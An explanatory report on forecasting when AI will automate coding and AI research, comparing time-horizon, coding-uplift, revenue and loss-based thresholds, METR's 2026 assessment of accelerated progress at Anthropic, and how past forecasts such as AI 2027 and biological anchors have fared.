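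The lower threshold brings the date forward by six to nine months, and the shorter doubling time brings it forward by 16 to 19 months. Kokotajlo's actual median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The new median is more than a year earlier than the table's date of September 2029 because his model also allows for AI speeding up research and for a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially.

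### Does the time horizon grow faster than exponentially?

Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project expects this partly because it thinks the horizon must eventually become infinite. It has also argued that a person who can do a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require more.

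If each doubling is shorter than the last by a fraction r, the time to complete n doublings is:

months needed = T × (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r

Here T is the length of the next doubling. The table uses a T of 4 months and the same starting point as before.

| Each doubling is shorter by | One-year horizon | Extra time for three years | Infinite horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | September 2029 | 6 months | never |
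| 5% | December 2028 | 4 months | October 2032 |
| 10% | May 2028 | 2 months | June 2029 |
| 15% | December 2027 | 1 month | April 2028 |

Going from 5% to 15% brings the one-year horizon forward by a year. Once doublings shorten by 10%, tripling the threshold changes the date by only two months.

The starting horizon also matters little. In the 10% row, an agent with a horizon of four seconds, about a thousand times shorter, would reach one year in January 2029, only eight months later. If a forecast barely depends on how capable AI is today, the assumed curve largely determines the result. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous critic titotal raised this problem with the model behind *AI 2027*, the project's 2025 scenario of how AI might automate its own development. titotal also objected that the curve fitted past horizons badly and had little justification.

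The project corrected some errors in response, but it kept faster-than-exponential growth as a possibility. One defence of the curve is that its parameters describe agents with today's horizons, and a forecaster would choose different ones for an agent limited to four seconds. That addresses the most extreme version of the objection, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide whether r should be 5% or 15%. The old model gave a median of December 2028 for a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and put his own median at 2030, which he later thought was closer to the truth.

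The measured horizons can't settle the argument yet. The doubling time fell from seven months to four, which might be part of a continuing acceleration or a one-time shift to faster exponential growth. Moss found that METR's data fit several curves about equally well.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues called the dispute one of the method's "huge weaknesses". They also admitted that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that perhaps no finite one does. An engineer who has worked on a program for years does more than complete a series of separate tasks, so an AI might need to outperform people on tasks of every length before a company would rather lose the engineer than the AI. In that case, the last column of the table applies.

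Any finite threshold also depends on the tasks used to measure it. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 50% horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. If horizons double every four months, a forecaster who measured progress on those easier tasks but kept a threshold meant for METR's would declare the milestone about 17 months too early.

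### How much faster would engineers have to work?

The project now prefers a threshold on the coding uplift of software engineers at a leading AI company. One of the forecasters suggested this in spring, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 timelines update* that a solid uplift trend would be significantly better evidence than METR's trend.

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

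months needed = doubling time × log2((threshold − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20:

5 × log2(19 / 1) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months

That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The full AI Futures Model gives a median uplift of 32 at that milestone, which the team thinks is a little high. Using 32 would make the date less than four months later.

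The present uplift is a bigger problem, because estimates of it differ so much. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two values.

| Present uplift | Where the value comes from | Automated Coder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's experiment | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's experiment | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

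METR thinks its results are too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The results were also six months old by August. If uplift was 1.2 in February, it would have grown to about 1.46 by August at Kokotajlo's rate, which brings the date in the second row forward to November 2028.

The staff survey probably errs in the other direction. METR (2026), reviewing a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. It is also unclear whether to use the median or the mean. *wunan's Shortform* quotes a thread on another Anthropic survey in which the median uplift among heavy users was 2 and the mean was above 3. In the simple model, the difference between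 2 and 3 is one doubling, or five months.

The doubling time depends even more on the surveys. Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose 12-fold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings. This implies a doubling time of about 2 months, which Lifland and colleagues lengthened to 3.5 because Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

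Lifland and colleagues point out that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect this doubling time if it stayed constant. That is true if everyone overstates the gain above 1 by the same factor. But the first value is so close to 1 that a small error in it changes the doubling time a lot. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.5, the corrected doubling time would be 4.8 months instead of 3.5. The two values also aren't quite comparable, since the first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean.

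Kwa tried to avoid relying on self-reports by estimating uplift from the amount of code Anthropic produces. Suppose a researcher spends half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. Then even instant coding could only double the researcher's code output. A much larger increase suggests that AI has sped up the other work too, unless much of the extra code has little value. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

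A reader of the August post raised a more basic objection to uplift as a threshold. Speeding up engineers, by any amount, doesn't prove that AI can work without them. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people take as long as before to do the other 5%. Uplift is then 20, but a company without engineers couldn't finish anything that depended on that 5%, so it would rather lose the AI than the engineers.

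To address this, the full model simulates which coding tasks AI can do at each level of capability and finds the level at which AI can do them all. This still requires an assumption about how soon AI can do the hardest tasks after it can do the rest. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thinks the limit might be the AI's alignment and its judgement about what is true, which may improve more slowly than its technical skill. In that case, extrapolating the past uplift trend would be too optimistic.

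### Revenue as a threshold

The other threshold the project added in August is the leading AI developer's annualised revenue, which is its latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Lifland and colleagues fitted an exponential curve relating revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder.

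Linking revenue to capability lets the model account for a compute slowdown or for AI speeding up research. If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, as it has recently, the past relationship implies that revenue will grow tenfold a year, which Anthropic had achieved for several years. The team expected revenue growth to slow soon and used medians of five- to sevenfold. If the milestone required 20 times today's revenue, the company would need 1.3 years at tenfold growth and 1.7 years at sixfold.

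Revenue figures don't rely on staff judging their own productivity, but they depend on many things besides capability. The team mentions profit margins and the share of computing power used to serve customers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog added that a lot of AI revenue in 2026 came from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. Strong competition could also keep prices low while capability rises.

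The trend also depends on which companies are counted. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the frontier companies combined, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company's own growth rate changed.

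### What a wrong threshold costs

Forecasters will probably choose the wrong value for any of these thresholds, so it matters how much an error would move the date. Tripling the required time horizon adds log2(3), or 1.6, doublings, which take about six months. In the loss example, raising the required text from 5,600 to 20,000 tokens raised the compute requirement about 4,000-fold. At Epoch AI's estimate of 10.7-fold growth in effective compute a year, the delay is:

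ln(4,000) / ln(10.7) = 3.5 years

The table makes the comparison fairer by tripling every threshold exactly.

| Tripled threshold | Assumed growth | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% time horizon | doubles every 4 months | 6 months |
| Revenue | sixfold a year | 7 months |
| Coding uplift, from 20 to 60 | uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months | 8 months |
| k-performance | effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year | 3 years |

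The loss-based date is about six times as sensitive as the horizon-based one because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. This is an advantage of measured capability, but errors of the same multiple aren't equally likely in the two variables. Epoch AI's 80% interval for k-performance covers a factor of 111, which corresponds to about 13 years of compute growth. A range of required horizons from one working month to ten working years covers a similar factor, 120, but corresponds to only 28 months. However, if no finite horizon is long enough, the true threshold lies outside any such range, and steady doubling never reaches it.

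The horizon forecast also looks better in this comparison because it stops at an earlier milestone. Its threshold is for automated coding, whereas the k-performance threshold is supposed to be for transformative AI itself. A forecaster who starts from the time horizon still has to estimate how long it will take to get from automated coding to transformative AI.

Both delays depend on recent growth continuing. If the growth rate of log effective compute halved and time-horizon growth slowed in proportion, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, a wrong threshold would shift either forecast by twice as much time.

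### Three methods with similar dates

The time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder in August. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied, and he became slightly more confident when the results agreed.

The three methods are not fully independent, because they all use the same simulation of compute, research labour and algorithmic progress. An error in that simulation would shift every date. The same people also chose the parameters, after years of thinking about when AI would automate coding. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift parameters. The data also overlap, since companies pay for coding agents largely because the agents make engineers faster.

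The forecasters' overall predictions in August, which include their adjustments to the model, disagree far more than the methods do:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three people had the same evidence and the same model, and their medians still span more than two years. The agreement between methods may therefore reflect each person's consistent judgement more than independent evidence.

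A simpler timelines model, which Thomas Kwa published at METR in February 2026, uses effective compute as its bridge variable instead of pretraining loss or the time horizon. It treats the share of AI research that AI can do as an S-shaped function of effective compute. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research was late 2032. A forecaster using this model doesn't have to choose a test score that corresponds to automation, but still has to guess how much effective compute each share of the work requires.

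### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A threshold can also be based on the speed of AI progress, as in Anthropic's safety policy, which has one for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as having two conditions. The first is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is met if automated research is plausibly the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

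METR investigated the speed of progress at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staff.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models the company has not released. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that AECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

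Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the estimates may differ because the index underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

It is also unclear whether progress sped up steadily or jumped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation, and adding recent ones raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump combined with a 1.63-fold faster trend also fits the data quite well. This matters for a forecast because a jump happens once, whereas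 a faster trend keeps adding to the gain.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

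Outsiders can't check these conclusions properly because Anthropic redacted evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not reach the same conclusion.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic wrote in an early November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

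### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling labour

Cotra argues that a twofold acceleration in overall progress implies a much larger uplift for researchers. This can be illustrated with growth rates from Astral Codex Ten, where physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. In natural logarithms, compute contributes 1.28 and algorithms 1.10, for a total of 2.38. If AI doubles the total to 4.76 without changing compute growth, algorithms must contribute 3.48, which is 3.2 times as much as before.

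Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where progress depends on the square root of labour and the square root of experimental compute, making progress 3.2 times faster takes 3.2 squared, or about ten, times as much labour. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to 3, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9. She raises her estimate to around 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

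The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because there is little evidence that staff can estimate their own uplift. The required uplift is also sensitive to the exponent assumed for labour. If the exponent were two-thirds instead of a half, the required uplift would be 3.2^1.5, or 5.7.

Cotra's uplift figure of 10 for Anthropic isn't directly comparable to the Automated Coder threshold of 20, because it covers all research labour, while the threshold covers only coding, which AI has probably sped up more.

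### From a faster pace to a date

In November the AI Futures Project replaced its August forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that METR's report implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This is consistent with METR's figures, since 80% of the additional 0.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. Even Kokotajlo's August version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

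They also shifted their focus to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The table shows each method's predicted date for the milestone.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
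| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion in capability | 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

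The forecast based on research taste gives the later date when it accounts for uncertainty in its parameters. The uplift-per-point method gives July if AI had hardly sped up research a year earlier, and December if the staff's reports of uplift are accurate.

The February 2027 date depends on selecting simulations to which the August model gave very low probability. This is reasonable if the model is basically right and reality is near one end of its predictions. If the model has the wrong structure, the selected simulations may be wrong about what comes next, even though they match the acceleration in November. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted dates moved later because the acceleration was then less abrupt.

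They had not worked out why the August model was wrong, but all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial, deliberate slowdown in development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. METR's report influenced them more than any other source, so the November dates depend heavily on evidence the public can't see.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warned that small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot. For example, in METR's estimate from all developers, if overall progress is 1.4 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, the acceleration due to AI is only about 1.3. That is roughly the top of the range that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected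 for 2026 before METR's report appeared.

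## Which kind of forecast has been closer to events so far?

Forecasts of measured capability have been closer, partly because they are almost the only ones anyone can check. A forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend predicts a value for every future month, and METR measures new models several times a year. The Direct Approach gives a probability for each year in which transformative AI might arrive but doesn't predict what models will be able to do before then, so for now there is little to check except its inputs.

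A compute-based forecast can miss because its inputs grow at an unexpected rate, because loss or measured capability responds to them differently than assumed, or because the threshold is wrong. A time horizon forecast fitted to dates has no other input, so any miss comes from the assumed growth of the horizon or from how METR measures it.

### Time horizons for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra published her forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured 50% horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent growth continued. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

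Seven weeks later, Cotra judged that median much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and at least some of the time it had solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

METR's staff had been about as cautious as Cotra was in January. In a rough poll in late 2025, when the longest measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, they gave an average probability of 68% to a horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% to one above 32 hours. This implies a median slightly above 20 hours. Only 10 people answered one question and 12 the other. They also gave a 40% chance that METR would have no comparable figure to report.

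The table compares these forecasts with two simple extrapolations from Opus 4.5 and with the latest measurement.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| METR staff, late 2025 | slightly above 20 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours |
| Opus 4.5, doubling every 7 months | 18 hours |
| Opus 4.5, doubling every 4 months | 47 hours |
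| Measured by November 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | about 40 hours |

The January forecasts were too low because the forecasters gave too much weight to the old doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would have reached 39 hours by late November, almost exactly what METR measured. Cotra's March guess now looks too high, since going from 40 hours to 100 takes about five months at recent rates. However, METR could still measure a longer horizon for a newer model before the year ends.

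Cotra's January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index implied a more accurate time horizon than the one she forecast directly. She expected the best score to rise from 154 to 169, about one year of growth at the recent rate. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, a year of growth multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, which would have given 37 hours.

These scores depend on an uncertain measurement. METR considered horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its old tasks, so nobody could have scored the forecasts without the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November. If the true horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, the January forecasts were about right.

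### AI 2027, graded by its own forecasters

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, made far more predictions than most forecasts. GPT-5 already looked like evidence against it that August. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, one reader pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the scenario's graph showed four hours by the end of the year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also reviewed progress that month and found it slower than in the fastest scenario.

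Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, turned each numerical prediction into a pace. If the scenario put an event six months after publication and it took nine, the pace was 0.67. Their overall grade in February 2026 was about 65%, but the individual results varied a lot:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
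| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the forecast. The 80% horizon grew 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the published graph, but that graph contained an error. It grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario. The second comparison is a fairer test of the model, but readers in 2025 saw the published curve.

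The scenario scored low on uplift because its starting value was too high. The AI Futures Project explains that it published the scenario before METR's study of how AI affects developers' speed, and had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. By late 2025, its estimate of uplift had only reached the level it originally assumed for the start of the year.

Forecasters in 2025 tended to overestimate benchmark scores and underestimate revenue. Respondents to a survey of AI forecasts predicted a score of 88% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Cotra was likewise too optimistic on nearly every benchmark in her 2025 forecasts, but she expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. Part of this gap may come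 from a starting figure for 2024 that was too low. Still, a forecaster who knew the benchmark scores in advance would probably have underestimated revenue too, so the error was in the step from capability to economic effect.

In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the grade for *AI 2027* to between 70 and 90%. Some of the improvement may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-Bench Verified. The scenario's largest remaining error was on how much the public would care about AI. They also thought it had probably been wrong about China, because they saw no sign that the government had merged the country's AI projects.

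The exact grade matters when forecasters use it to adjust the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* has AI begin its rapid takeoff at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication:

21 / 0.65 = 32 months, or December 2027

At 90% of the pace, it would begin in March 2027. This method assumes that the scenario will keep running late by the same factor as in its first year, which is doubtful if AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

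The scenario's forecast is far less accurate when compared with work inside AI companies. Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times as long as Google's. The gap is mostly because results on clean tasks don't carry over well to messy ones, and the scenario's curve was for coding tasks like METR's.

### A surprise within three months

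The AI Futures Project's simulation missed in the opposite direction, by being too slow. Even its most aggressive version in August assigned a probability of less than 4% to the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November from METR's assessment of Anthropic. They estimated that this acceleration was five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, which had seemed too fast in August.

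METR was confident that training compute was not the cause. So if the inference is right, the model probably underestimated how much capable AI speeds up research, which is an error in the link from capability to its effects.

The inference may also be wrong. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report, the blogger notes that OpenAI's progress on the capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving at about four times its original rate. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, so Anthropic may have got its gains from reinforcement learning later. In that case the August model failed to predict a delayed improvement in training, and its low probability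 for an acceleration caused by AI may have been reasonable.

Greenblatt also changed his forecast during 2026. In his post for Redwood Research, he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Forecasts based on capability get tested often, but their long-range conclusions can change a lot within a year.

### What the Direct Approach got right and wrong

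Epoch AI's model gave a 10% probability to transformative AI by 2025. It did not arrive, but this says very little about the model. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that the model was right and that a rival model, which gave 2025 no chance at all, was right. After 2025 passed, they should have lowered their confidence in Epoch AI's model only from 50% to 47%. The end of 2030 will be a much better test, since the model gave a 57% probability by then. (Epoch AI also said that the output was not its researchers' overall view of when transformative AI would arrive.)

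Forecasts of growth in training spending are easier to score. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), by John Crox, uses Epoch AI's later estimate that spending grows about 2.5-fold (150%) a year.

| Forecast | Growth in training spending per year |
| --- | --- |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 6–11% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 6–20% |
| Direct Approach, May 2023 | 34–91% |
| Direct Approach, October 2023 | 146–246% |
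| Epoch AI's later estimate | about 150% |

The tournament's forecasters were badly wrong on this input, and Epoch AI's first range was also too low. Its revised range barely includes the later estimate, though much of the data behind that estimate predates the forecast.

Individual training runs give a second check. Starting from $61 million in 2023, the revised range implies that the largest run of 2025 would cost between $370 million and $730 million. In a reply under the post, Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The range also implies a run of at least $900 million in 2026, but in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company had yet done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5. They were very unsure, because companies reveal so little about their training compute.

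Algorithmic progress has been close to the forecast. Epoch AI's 2023 range was equivalent to a 1.6- to 4.5-fold improvement a year, and its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the improvement at about threefold. So the Direct Approach's inputs have been reasonably accurate since the October 2023 revision. Its distinctive claim, that AI would become transformative at a certain loss, remains untested.

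### Why biological anchors was late

Cotra's biological anchors report and Tom Davidson's model, which built on it, used compute rather than loss as the bridge variable, but they depend on much the same inputs as the Direct Approach. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's projections of spending and hardware prices were nearly right. Her largest error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was 200%.

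She had based that number mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match an older system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered the rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative task. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much compute AI would need, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Crox's update of Davidson's model lets us compare the two explanations, because it changes the growth rates and the requirement separately:

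| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Correcting the inputs explains only about half of the shift. Crox also lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, and that change alone moves the date further than the faster growth does. Epoch AI measured the growth rates, so the input error is well established, but the lower requirement rests on Crox's guess that AI systems in 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. The original requirement may have been wrong too, but it is too early to tell by how much.

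### Loss against capability, 2022 to 2026

Outsiders had little chance to check loss until November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same private code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

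Pretraining loss did not reflect a large gain in capability during the slow period. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, this difference equals about 18 months of progress. A forecaster who had predicted o3's loss perfectly would still have missed this gain, because much of it came from reinforcement learning. The error came from using loss to link compute to impact, so better estimates of compute would not have prevented it.

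In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Loss fell suddenly, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a METR research note. A forecaster who translated the fall directly into capability would have predicted a jump that the indices don't show. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise without much change in loss, and that OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of output tokens to different degrees over time.

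Between February and November 2026, loss fell by an amount that would have taken about five years at the old rate. The fall probably began with an increase in pretraining compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, extending the old loss trend would have failed to predict the drop because pretraining compute did not grow steadily.

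It is unclear how far this applies to other companies. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026 too, but that the speedup is less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so their curves can't be compared directly.
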